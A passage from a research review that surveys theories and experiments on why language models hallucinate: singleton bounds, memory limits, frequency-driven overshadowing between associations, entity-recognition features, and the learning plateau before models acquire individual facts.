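The list of three ways is also incomplete. Many facts are partly predictable, such as a birthplace from a surname. An order that helped a model learn such a pattern could reduce hallucination about people who weren't in its training data. LeDoux's experiment with clock arithmetic showed that order can determine whether a small network learns a rule. The singleton bound doesn't indicate how large this effect might be for facts that follow rules.

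Researchers cannot simply compare a commercial model's hallucination rate with its minimum and attribute the rest to order, because the minimum depends on the model's miscalibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, note that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown outside an experiment. When they treated the bound as an equation and estimated how strongly the singleton rate and miscalibration each affected hallucination, the results varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The bound is more useful for predicting that hallucination will rise with more singletons and better calibration than for forecasting how much a particular model will hallucinate.

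### When the data contains every fact

Models have often made up references to books and articles. This seems to contradict the singleton account, because authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala reply that the bound is only a minimum and that such errors may come from limited capacity. A model has to store a huge amount besides titles in its weights, and it stores it less reliably than a database does.

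Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, quantify this problem using a long list of claims, a few of which are true at random. The model sees every true claim in training and then scores each claim on the list. A user accepts all claims that score above some threshold. If the scores carry at most R units of information per true claim, where a unit is about 1.44 bits, a user who accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones.

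With three units per fact, the minimum share of false claims accepted is about 5%. For a birthday, about 18 of the 364 wrong dates would pass. Reducing this to one wrong date takes about 5.9 units, or 8.5 bits, which is almost exactly the information needed to pick one date out of 365. If the user sets a stricter threshold that rejects 10% of true claims, the minimum for three units falls from 5% to about 2.5%. The formula is exact only in the limit where true claims are a vanishing fraction of the list, and it gives the share of false claims accepted, not the share of answers that are wrong.

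Xu and colleagues then add facts that follow from rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that knows the rule can work out that Carol is Alice's grandmother. They divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

- the rules
- the separate facts that no rule supplies
- a record of which examples happened to be in the training set

Rules, the record of examples and separate facts all draw on the same limited memory. Suppose a model can retain four million units and has to learn one million separate facts. If it uses one million units for rules and the record of examples, three units remain for each fact, and the minimum is 5%. If it could use all four million for the separate facts, the minimum would be 1.8%. Learning more rules can therefore make a model worse at telling true from false about facts the rules don't cover.

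Xu and colleagues looked for this trade-off by training models of several sizes on invented family-style relations. They counted the wrong claims that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true one. More rules led to more such claims when model size and the number of training facts were held fixed. Larger models did better. For small and medium models, adding more examples of rule-derived facts helped only up to a point.

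This is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that a model can fail on facts it has seen. But the theory gives limits on what a model could retain and does not describe how training divides memory between rules and facts, which order might affect. The experiments did not test this, because they changed the mix of examples and the number of rules but not the order.

### Objections to the bounds

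Kalai and Vempala argue that singletons can be common even in a dataset as large as the web, because developers remove duplicates and because in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Well-known facts come to mind most easily, but the minutes of a public meeting may contain many facts that no one repeats. These points make a substantial singleton rate plausible, but they don't establish the rate for any real training set.

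More data reduces hallucination if it leaves fewer facts unseen and the model innovates less as a result, but it won't eliminate hallucination in a model that continues to innovate. Das and Srivastava's minimum hallucination rate depends on the innovation rate and not directly on the size of the dataset. In one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, a correction grows with the number of documents until the minimum falls to zero, but Das and Srivastava show that this is a weakness of the bound, not evidence that enough data would solve the problem.

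Kalai and Vempala also concede that, unlike in their model, a real document usually contains several facts, and facts overlap. They say this could make language models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their minimum would not apply.

The most detailed objection is to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it gives a model almost no chance of making a discovery, meaning a true statement that isn't in its training data. Because some untested scientific ideas are much more promising than others, the paper adds a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. For every false frontier statement, a model should produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones. That is one discovery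 per hallucination if each candidate has an even chance of being true, and one per nine hallucinations if each has a one in ten chance.

The singleton rate also limits discovery. If the singleton rate is 20% and candidates are true at most half the time, a well-calibrated model can put at most about 10% of its probability on discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this link by training models on datasets with different singleton rates, in materials science and in the study of how DNA controls genes. The models had to produce chemical formulas or DNA changes that matched results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Higher singleton rates led to more discoveries in both fields and in two families of models. The link weakened when repeated training made calibration worse.

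These experiments varied how often facts appeared, not their order, and counted discoveries rather than false statements. But they suggest that lowering hallucination by removing singletons or disturbing calibration could also lead to fewer discoveries in science, where some guesses are worth testing. The loss should be much smaller for birthdays, since a random date is almost never right.

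## How does repeating some facts more than others lead to false answers?

The singleton bound concerns facts that a model has seen once or never. A model can also be wrong about a fact it has seen many times, if a competing association appeared much more often. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a question about which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, has links to Warner Bros. Records but none to an act called the All-Stars. Both men have links to Warner, but Clapton also has one to the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, possibly because his name appears with Warner's much more often in the training data and this outweighs the clue that rules him out.

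### Competition between associations

Tong and colleagues describe such a question as a contest between two associations, which they call keys. One key leads to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. If the model can retrieve both, then

odds of the right answer ∝ (frequency of right key ÷ frequency of wrong key) × (fit of question to right key ÷ fit of question to wrong key)

The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in pretraining, and the second compares how well each fits the question's wording. Suppose the wrong association was ten times as common, but the right one fits the question four times as well. If nothing else mattered, the odds of the right answer would be 4 to 10, and the model would give the wrong answer a probability of about 71%. The formula combines Bayes' rule with the assumption that the model's associations mirror the counts in its training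 data.

The researchers looked for this contest in a real model by asking it which of two scientists fits a set of clues. They chose 1,084 questions for which separate tests had shown that Llama 3.1 8B had the relevant knowledge, but it still answered 461 of them wrongly. For 91 of these errors, they found one clue that made the model more likely to choose the wrong scientist and another that made it more likely to choose the right one. The model gave the right name in 37.9% of repeated answers. Blanking out the misleading clue raised this to 52.4%, and blanking out the helpful one lowered it to 15.4%. Blanking out unrelated words of the same length had much less effect.

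Strong associations were about as common in the questions that the model answered correctly as in those it got wrong. However, more pairs of clues conflicted in the questions it got wrong (19.3%, against 13.7%).

None of this shows that training frequency created the associations, so Tong and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person, some of which linked the person to one of two institutions, B and F. In each pair, the person who would later be the right answer appeared often with F and rarely with B, and the reverse was true of the other person. For each person, two sentences stated the rare link, between two and 28 stated the frequent link, and the rest stated a neutral fact. The number of sentences stating the frequent link was the "dose". The researchers shuffled all 4,000 sentences, so the experiment varied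 frequency and not order. For each dose, they reloaded the same starting model and trained its last four layers for two epochs.

In the test, the model read short biographies of both people and had to choose between them. The question asked for one fact and ruled out another. The right person had only the first, and the other person had only the second. Both biographies also mentioned the same institution, either B or F, so the institution didn't affect which answer was right. The researchers measured how much more the model preferred the wrong name when the biographies mentioned B than when they mentioned F. If training frequency had no effect, this difference should be close to zero.

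| Model | Difference with equal exposure | Difference at the highest dose | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | .028 | .232 | .221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .002 | .064 | .054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | .013 | .564 | .531 |

The slope is how much the difference increases, along a fitted line, as the dose goes from zero to its maximum. The differences are in average log-probability per token of the name. The slope was positive in all nine runs, three for each model. Ministral's .564 multiplies the odds of the wrong name by about 1.8 per token, while Llama's .064 multiplies them by only about 1.07.

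This is good evidence that frequency alone can bias a model towards a wrong answer, even when the prompt contains the right one. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the slopes for Ministral and Llama differ by a factor of ten. The experiment also measured a preference between two names rather than the number of false answers, and the model could not answer "I don't know". The training updated part of a finished model on a small dataset, so the effect in pretraining could be larger or smaller.

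These errors seem to depend on how strongly a name is associated with a particular award, role or institution. General fame does not explain them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), who introduced the scientist questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For one version of Claude, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others.

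Competition of this kind is only one cause of false answers. When Tong and colleagues sorted errors by apparent cause, a distracting association accounted for about 35% of errors on the full set of scientist questions but only 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general trivia. Most of the trivia errors came from missing or wrong knowledge.

### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which a model seems to ignore the word that makes a question unusual. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. The common association between "North Korea" and Kim had overshadowed the word "singer".

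A simple case is a model trained on two phrases with overlapping wording, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If the first is much more common, the model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" too. Every training statement is true, but the model has combined two of them into a false one.

The training loss helps to explain why. Suppose a model ignores the distinguishing word and predicts the ending only from the shared words. If the common statement is twice as frequent as the rare one, the lowest average loss it can reach is about 0.64. If the common statement is 100 times as frequent, that figure falls to about 0.06. Learning to use the distinguishing word would remove almost all of this loss in both cases, so it reduces the loss far less when the imbalance is larger.

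Zhang and colleagues measure overshadowing with a relative hallucination rate, R. This is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives the common answer to the common question, where it is correct. If these are 45% and 90%, R is 0.5. They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, with the common statements between two and 100 times as frequent as the rare ones, and found that

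R = α log(P/P₀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to R, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because the logarithm keeps growing while a probability cannot exceed one.

Two similar formulas relate R to prompt length and model size. R rises as the distinguishing word makes up a smaller part of the prompt and as the model gets larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise more readily from common patterns and so suppress the rare exceptions. They report the same logarithmic pattern after fine-tuning existing models on invented facts.

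Because P is a ratio, doubling the exposures of every fact should leave R unchanged. Taken literally, the formula implies that a fact with 1,000 exposures can be overshadowed as badly as one with ten, if its competitor is also a hundred times as common as the other fact's competitor. The follow-up paper *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) also treats this ratio as the main cause.

The model may still contain the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues devised a text generation method that compares the model's predictions with and without certain words of the prompt, then amplifies the difference those words make. Without further training, this improved factual accuracy by 27.9% on their test of overshadowing. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a low probability for the truth combined with a high probability for a falsehood. This would also explain why a false answer caused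 by overshadowing can sound confident.

### Facts too rare to learn

Sometimes the model never stores the rare fact. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies with ordinary web text and found a sharp threshold in the share of biographies needed for the model to learn them. With 320,000 biographies, a model of 70 million weights learned almost none of them when they made up 25% or less of the training tokens. Above 30%, accuracy rose steadily. A model of 410 million weights, with four times as many biographies, had almost zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the tokens and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

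Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still close to zero. Accuracy depended on each fact's share of the training rather than its total number of exposures.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating training as a way of filling a limited memory. Suppose the loss on web text falls with memory M as C + A/M^α. One more unit of memory spent on web text then lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Spending that unit on a fact lowers the loss by about f, the frequency with which training calls for the fact. Ignoring the exact share of web text in the mix, the fact is worth storing only if

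f > αA/M^(α+1)

The frequency threshold for learning a fact falls as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text. With facts of varying frequency, the measured exponent relating the threshold to model size was 1.152; the predicted value was 1.283. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Three families of released models showed a similar trend, with Wikipedia page views used to estimate how common each fact was.

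Discarding some facts can therefore help a model learn more of them overall. A 410-million-weight model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the training tokens. When the researchers kept only 56.25% of the people and repeated their biographies more often, accuracy over the whole set rose to 39.81%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy fell back to almost zero because each biography was again too rare. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, removing half the people let the model learn four times as many facts. Adding short summaries, which state the same facts in fewer tokens, let it learn up to 20 times as many.

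Gu and colleagues measured accuracy, not hallucination. Their results also seem to conflict with the finding that larger models overshadow more. Both could be true if a larger model can store rarer facts but is also more likely to apply a common pattern to a question that resembles it. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model that lacks a fact could still answer "I don't know", and whether it does seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the subject of the question.

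Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a language model recognises a subject. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler patterns, called features, that researchers can often interpret. Some features were active for people, films and other subjects that the model could recall facts about, and others for unfamiliar ones. By changing the strength of these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the features in a model that had only been pretrained, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

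Researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused to answer questions by default. Its "can't answer" features were active whenever a user asked a question, unless features for a familiar name suppressed them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

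The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined without intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

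Repeating a person's name in training can therefore have a different effect from repeating a fact about them. If a name appears in a thousand articles and the person's birthday in none, the model may recognise the name, treat a question about the birthday as answerable and then guess. The experiments support each step of this account, but the researchers did not count how often the names appeared in training. A more direct test would train a model on synthetic biographies, with some invented people appearing in hundreds of texts that never mention their birthdays. The features also explain only part of the behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers needed strong interventions to change the answers, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

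Other factors can matter more than whether a model recognizes the subject. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models usually decline to describe little-known people, while others always produce a confident biography. The kind of question can matter too. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used questions about invented subjects, which a model should always refuse to answer. It proposes that models are more likely to make up an answer when a simple general rule links subjects to plausible answers, because the rule supplies a guess even for a subject that doesn't exist.

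### Repeating a chosen part of the data

Repeating every fact equally may not be the best way to prevent false answers. Uneven repetition can cause them, but *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* found that repeating a small part of the data could reduce hallucination.

Miao and Kearns first trained a simple model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on film facts with varying singleton rates. As the rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four small language models on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%, and these models also hallucinated less at lower rates.

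Next they kept the dataset fixed, with a singleton rate of about 28%. For the last third of training, they gave a model called T5-Small ten copies of a random 5% of the biographies. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

The repeated 5% made up about a third of the training examples in that stage, so the model wrote about those people far more often than the original data would justify. This mismatch is miscalibration, the term subtracted in the singleton bound. The model hallucinated less because it shifted probability from uncertain biographies to a few it had learned well. In the film experiment, repeating every example equally had no such effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

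Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the model wrote freely, so the model could improve its score by writing repeatedly about the same few people. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level after the repetition began. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving, although hallucination stayed high. A user asking about someone outside the repeated 5% would therefore have had little reason to prefer the model trained with repetition, even though it hallucinated less.

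The effect of the copies also depended on when they appeared in training and on the kind of model. In two T5 models, which process the whole input before they start to write, late repetition reduced hallucination and early repetition made little difference. In two GPT-2 models, which read only from left to right as most current language models do, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10% and late repetition increased it. Repeating examples at both stages had no clear benefit in either kind. This suggests that the timing of repetition can change its effect, but these are small, old models, and Miao and Kearns could only guess at why the two kinds differed.

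### When repeated documents do most harm

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting everything else. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million weights on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from repeated documents. The researchers varied only the makeup of that 10%, from a large set of documents repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times. They scattered the copies at random through training, so this experiment also tested frequency, not order.

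An intermediate number of repetitions did the most harm. The smallest model had its highest loss on new text when each repeated document appeared about 1,400 times, and the largest when each appeared about 155 times. For the largest model, the repeated set then contained about 4.5 million tokens. Across the experiments, the worst setting raised the loss by 1.0 to 4.2% compared with no repetition. These small increases matter because the largest model could have reached the same loss without repetition using about two thirds of the computation.

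A likely reason is the trade-off between memorising the repeated documents and learning patterns that apply to other text. A large set repeated a few times is still fairly varied, and a tiny set takes little memory. But a medium-sized set can take up a lot of memory while teaching the model little about anything else. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of language models.

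The study measured loss on unseen text, not hallucination, so it does not show that an intermediate number of repeats causes the most false answers. It also does not contradict Miao and Kearns, whose models produced fewer false statements even as they moved away from the original distribution.

### Why frequency can be a poor predictor

Since frequency has such strong effects in controlled experiments, counting words in the training data might predict hallucination. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two models whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training data are public. They counted how often short phrases from each question and answer appeared in that data.

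For general knowledge questions, how often the question's phrases appeared in the training data only weakly predicted whether the answer would be right. Using phrase counts to choose between a random right answer and a random wrong one would succeed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own probabilities were a better predictor. Very common answers were often false, which is consistent with models defaulting to familiar responses. But a phrase count only roughly measures exposure to a fact, because the words of a question can appear millions of times without the answer.

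Popular and obscure subjects can also produce different kinds of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated hallucinations that draw on a real association with the subject from those that don't. In an open model from Meta, hallucinations based on a real association arose mainly for popular subjects, while the others were more common for obscure ones. A single correlation between popularity and hallucination could miss both patterns because they partly cancel out.

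The clearest contrary result comes from medicine. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms, to phrases in 272 hospital discharge summaries. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US edition. Without a search tool, between 11% and 19% of the models' codes were hallucinations. The researchers then used another 100,000 summaries to estimate how common each medical concept was. The correlation between frequency and hallucination was −0.0386, so frequency accounted for about 0.15% of the variation.

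This is strong evidence that a concept's frequency in hospital notes does little to predict whether a model will invent a code for it, but weaker evidence about the effect of its frequency in training data. Doctors write "hypertension" constantly but rarely put its numerical code beside it, and a model can learn the link only from text that contains both. The correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits the data. If hallucination changes with the logarithm of frequency, as in the overshadowing formula, a few extremely common concepts could hide much of the relationship.

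The definition of hallucination matters even more here, because Born and colleagues did not count a wrong code as a hallucination if the code existed. For example, a model might give the code for ordinary hypertension to a patient with a rare form of it. That is the kind of error that competition from a common fact should cause, but it would not be counted. When the researchers showed the models which phrases to code, between 48% and 65% of the real codes the models gave were wrong. The study did not report whether these errors were more common for rare concepts.

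## Why does hallucination begin when a model starts to learn facts?

A model can hallucinate even if every fact in its training data appears equally often and in random order. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on such data and tested it during training on people who weren't in the data. At first, the model spread its probability over all the possible answers about these people. It became confident in wrong answers about them just as it began to learn facts about the people it had seen. Uneven frequency and unusual order both changed how soon the model began to learn, so they may also change when hallucination begins.

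### Measuring what the model doesn't know

The standard training set described 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. A program picked every value independently, so no attribute could be predicted from another. For each training example, it chose a person at random, wrote one sentence per attribute using one of 20 patterns, and shuffled the six sentences. The researchers reserved five other patterns per attribute for testing, and these differed from person to person.

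Varied wording helps a model recall facts, especially when they are phrased in a new way. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on similar biographies. With only one biography per person, the model reproduced 51% of the attributes in the familiar wording but only 3% in new wording. With five biographies per person, it reproduced about 83% in both.

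Zucchet and colleagues' model had eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. It trained for 16,000 steps on batches of 128 biographies, which is about two million biographies in total, or 32 per person.

They compared the model's loss with a "no-knowledge baseline", the lowest loss possible when predicting only from how common each answer is. This baseline equals the entropy of the attribute values. When all values are equally common, the entropy is the natural logarithm of their number: 4.6 for the 100 subjects of study and 6.7 for the 800 cities. Averaged over the six attributes, the baseline is about 6.8. A lower loss on people in the training data means the model has learned something about them.

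### The three phases of learning

The loss on people in the training data went through three phases:

1. **General statistics.** The model quickly learned which values go with each attribute, for example that a city follows "is a native of". Its loss fell to the baseline.
2. **Plateau.** The loss then stayed at the baseline, and the model got almost no attributes right.
3. **Individual facts.** The loss fell below the baseline as the model began to link people to their own attributes.

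The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the population doubles the time it takes for everyone to appear a given number of times, so this growth supports the explanation that the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person. The researchers also considered that the weights could be in a nearly flat region of the loss, where gradients give little guidance.

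The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models with 163 million and 400 million weights, and in a recurrent model. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another artificial setting. The pattern therefore seems reliable for this kind of task.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, had already derived the same pattern for a very simple model. They trained it on 16 subjects and four relations, with eight possible answers to each relation. The loss fell from about 3.5, the value expected from guessing among all 32 answers, to about 2.1, the value expected from guessing among the eight that fit the relation. It stayed there for a while before falling to zero.

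They call this plateau the "hallucination" stage. When asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage names the capital of a random country. By Zucchet and colleagues' measure, hallucination hasn't started yet, because the model gives each possible answer a suitably low probability. Both descriptions are reasonable because, like the calibrated guesser of birthdays, a model on the plateau usually writes something false, but its probabilities still reflect its uncertainty. After the plateau, the probabilities become misleading too.

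### The route from a name to a fact

The model in these experiments is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Transformers combine attention layers and feed-forward layers. In an attention layer, the model gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Earlier research suggests that they work like a lookup table, in which the representation of a name retrieves facts about the person.

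According to that research, a model recalls a birthplace in three steps:

1. The first attention layer combines the person's first, middle and last names at the position of the last name.
2. Feed-forward layers use the combined name to look up what the model has stored about the person.
3. The final attention layer picks out the birthplace and carries it to the position where the model needs it.

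Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts until the third step works. Before then, when the model predicts the wrong birthplace, the gradients spread over many irrelevant tokens and little of the correction reaches the name. The model therefore learns very slowly what to store at the name.

They tested this with an experiment called attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several points. Then they trained a new model from the same initial weights on the same examples, but replaced its attention weights with those that one of the saved copies produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else.

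The new model had no plateau when it used attention from a copy saved after the plateau. Later copies generally helped more, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. However, attention from copies saved after 500 or 1,000 steps was worse than attention from an untrained model. In that early phase, the model attends to words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "born", and less to names. This helps it learn general statistics but slows its learning of individual facts.

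The experiment shows that good attention patterns are enough to remove the plateau. The evidence for the particular circuit is weaker, because it is only a correlation: the model's attention from the answer to the name rose throughout the plateau, which is consistent with the argument. The recurrent model, which doesn't use attention, also had a plateau, so the bottleneck may be whatever mechanism moves information from the name to the answer.

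### Confident answers about strangers

The researchers looked for hallucination by measuring the loss on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. This loss rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, while the loss on people in the training data was falling. The model had started to assign high probabilities to wrong attributes.

The model remained less confident about strangers than about people it had seen in training. On average, it gave its most likely token a lower probability for strangers, and its predictions were more spread out. So its probabilities contain some information about whether it has seen a person.

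It is uncertain how usable that information is. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* describes a classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a question concerns people from the fine-tuning data, people left out of it, or both. It was right about 67–69% of the time, but only about 50% of the time on questions that mixed the two groups.

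Zucchet and colleagues suggest that hallucination may be a counterpart to accurate recall, but they did not establish why the two appear together. The recall circuit is a plausible explanation. During the plateau, the model's prediction barely depends on the person's name, so an unfamiliar name makes no difference, but once the circuit works, the name determines the answer. An unfamiliar name is still made of familiar parts, because the 64,000 people share 900 first names and 1,000 last names. It will therefore resemble the names of some people in the training data, and the circuit may return facts about them.

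The paper also conjectures that adding people to a simple lookup memory of fixed size would bring the representations of their names closer together. This would make it harder for the model to distinguish strangers from people it has learned about, so it should hallucinate more. The researchers left this for future work, along with the question of which of those learned people influence an answer about a stranger.

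The training data also does little to discourage overconfidence about new names. After 3,000 steps, each person has appeared six times on average, and only about one in 400 has not appeared yet. From then on, almost every name in training is one the model has already seen, so overconfidence about new names adds almost nothing to the training loss. In real pretraining, new names keep appearing, so the effect could be weaker.

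### Could limited memory be the reason?

Guo and Li (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. Their setting is close to that of Xu and colleagues, in which a model with limited memory scores a long list of claims, a few of them true at random. Guo and Li prove that the best such model gives the same high score to every true claim and to a fraction q of the false claims, and a score of zero to all other false claims. The model therefore neither forgets facts nor gives uncertain claims a middling score.

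The fraction q is the same minimum that Xu and colleagues give, and each extra bit of memory per fact halves it. If true and false claims count equally in training, the shared score is 1/(1 + q).

| Memory per fact | False claims that score as high as facts | Score they share with facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100% | 50% |
| 1 bit | 50% | 67% |
| 3 bits | 12.5% | 89% |
| 6 bits | 1.6% | 98% |

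When the model has no memory for facts, it gives every claim the same uninformative score. As it stores more, it mistakes fewer false claims for facts, but its confidence in those false claims rises exactly as fast as its confidence in the facts. This resembles the onset of hallucination that Zucchet and colleagues observed.

Guo and Li checked the prediction by training small transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings of the same length. Some of the other strings scored as high as the memorised ones. The models used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Fine-tuning a two-billion-weight model on 10,000 book numbers or random ID numbers gave similar results, with information use 14–22% above the minimum.

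The theory describes the best possible model for a given amount of memory, not how a model changes during training. Guo and Li also trained their models on examples labelled as false, which ordinary pretraining doesn't provide. The theory may therefore explain why hallucination begins when a model starts to learn facts, but this hasn't been tested.

Zucchet and colleagues found lower confidence for strangers, but this may not contradict the theory because they reported averages. An average can be lower because the model is slightly less sure about every stranger, or because it is fully confident about some and unsure about the rest. A confidence threshold could remove most hallucinations without also removing many correct answers only in the first case. The distribution of confidence across individual strangers would show which case is true.

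### Do the phases appear in natural text?

The evidence from ordinary pretraining is less direct. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 160 well-known facts, using 40 copies saved during training and the finished model. The model got the first token right for 80% of answers that were places after roughly 100 billion tokens of training, but took about 290 billion to reach 80% for people's names. Hakimi and colleagues think names took longer because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes the right name harder to pick out.

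They also traced which attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, contributed to each answer. Heads with a general role dominated early in training. Over the whole period, their number rose from 94 to 233, while the number of heads specific to a single fact's answer rose from 11 to 99. The roles of feed-forward layers changed less. These results fit a sequence in which general mechanisms develop before individual facts are learned, but they did not test for a plateau or measure hallucination.

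Studies of continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains on new text, support the same conclusion. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracked the parts of a small model that helped recall new facts. According to the summary in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the connections between these parts change a lot at first and then settle, after which training mainly improves the computations within the parts. Upper layers first develop a way to retrieve the knowledge, and lower layers later enrich that knowledge. The model also absorbs new facts more easily when they relate to things it already knows.

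A model can learn a real fact and later lose it. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for viewing a model's predictions during training, includes a few examples from models of 14 to 160 million weights. The largest model made "Paris" its top answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower at step 32,000. By step 143,000, "Paris" had dropped to third place with a probability of 2.2%. The two smaller models never ranked it first. These examples are single prompts, so they are weak evidence of how common such losses are.

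The relation between population size and plateau length may not hold in natural text either. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-weight model on a mixture of synthetic biographies and web pages, and measured how long it took to reach a given accuracy. When biographies made up more than about 40% of the mixture, the time grew in proportion to the inverse of their share. Below that, it grew exponentially or faster. When biographies made up a quarter of the mixture, training took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares. Any one kind of fact is a tiny share of real training data, so a small model might never leave the plateau for many facts.

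### Shortening the plateau with common people

If the plateau ends when the model has seen the same people often enough, making some people more common should shorten it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by giving the person at position i in a list a probability proportional to 1/i^α. Everyone is equally common when α is zero. In a standard run with 64,000 people and α at 0.7, the most common person would appear in about 23,000 biographies and the least common in about ten.

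The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the few most common people.

A follow-up paper, *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), explains the benefit with a toy model. The model reads a sequence of T tokens, only one of which matters, and has to learn both which token to attend to and what to do with it. At first it attends to all tokens equally, which dilutes the useful signal by a factor of T. It also can't learn which token to attend to until it has partly learned what to do with it. Progress is slow until the two kinds of learning start to reinforce each other, and then the loss drops sharply.

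Now suppose that the important token is the same one in a fraction p of the examples. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

√d × T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

where d is the number of dimensions that describe a token. With 64 dimensions, repeating one token in 10% of examples shortens the plateau by about 17%, and repeating it in half of them cuts it to about a quarter. The model learns to handle the repeated token quickly, which shows it where to look, and this helps with all the other tokens. In a separate test, small transformers had to recall items from earlier in a sequence. Making some items more common across the training set roughly halved the time they needed, but too much repetition led to shortcuts that failed on data without it.

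Uneven frequencies shorten the plateau, but equal frequencies are better once the model is learning individual facts, because how fast it learns the whole population then depends mainly on the people who appear least often. Zucchet and colleagues found that uneven frequencies led to the model knowing more at the end of training when the population was large or training was short, since the plateau then takes up a larger part of the run.

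### A schedule that starts with fewer people

Uneven frequency helps early in training and hurts later, so the researchers tried a curriculum they call a warm-up. The model trains first on a subset of people, then on everyone equally. This gave better final results than equal frequencies throughout or the best fixed power law, especially with large populations.

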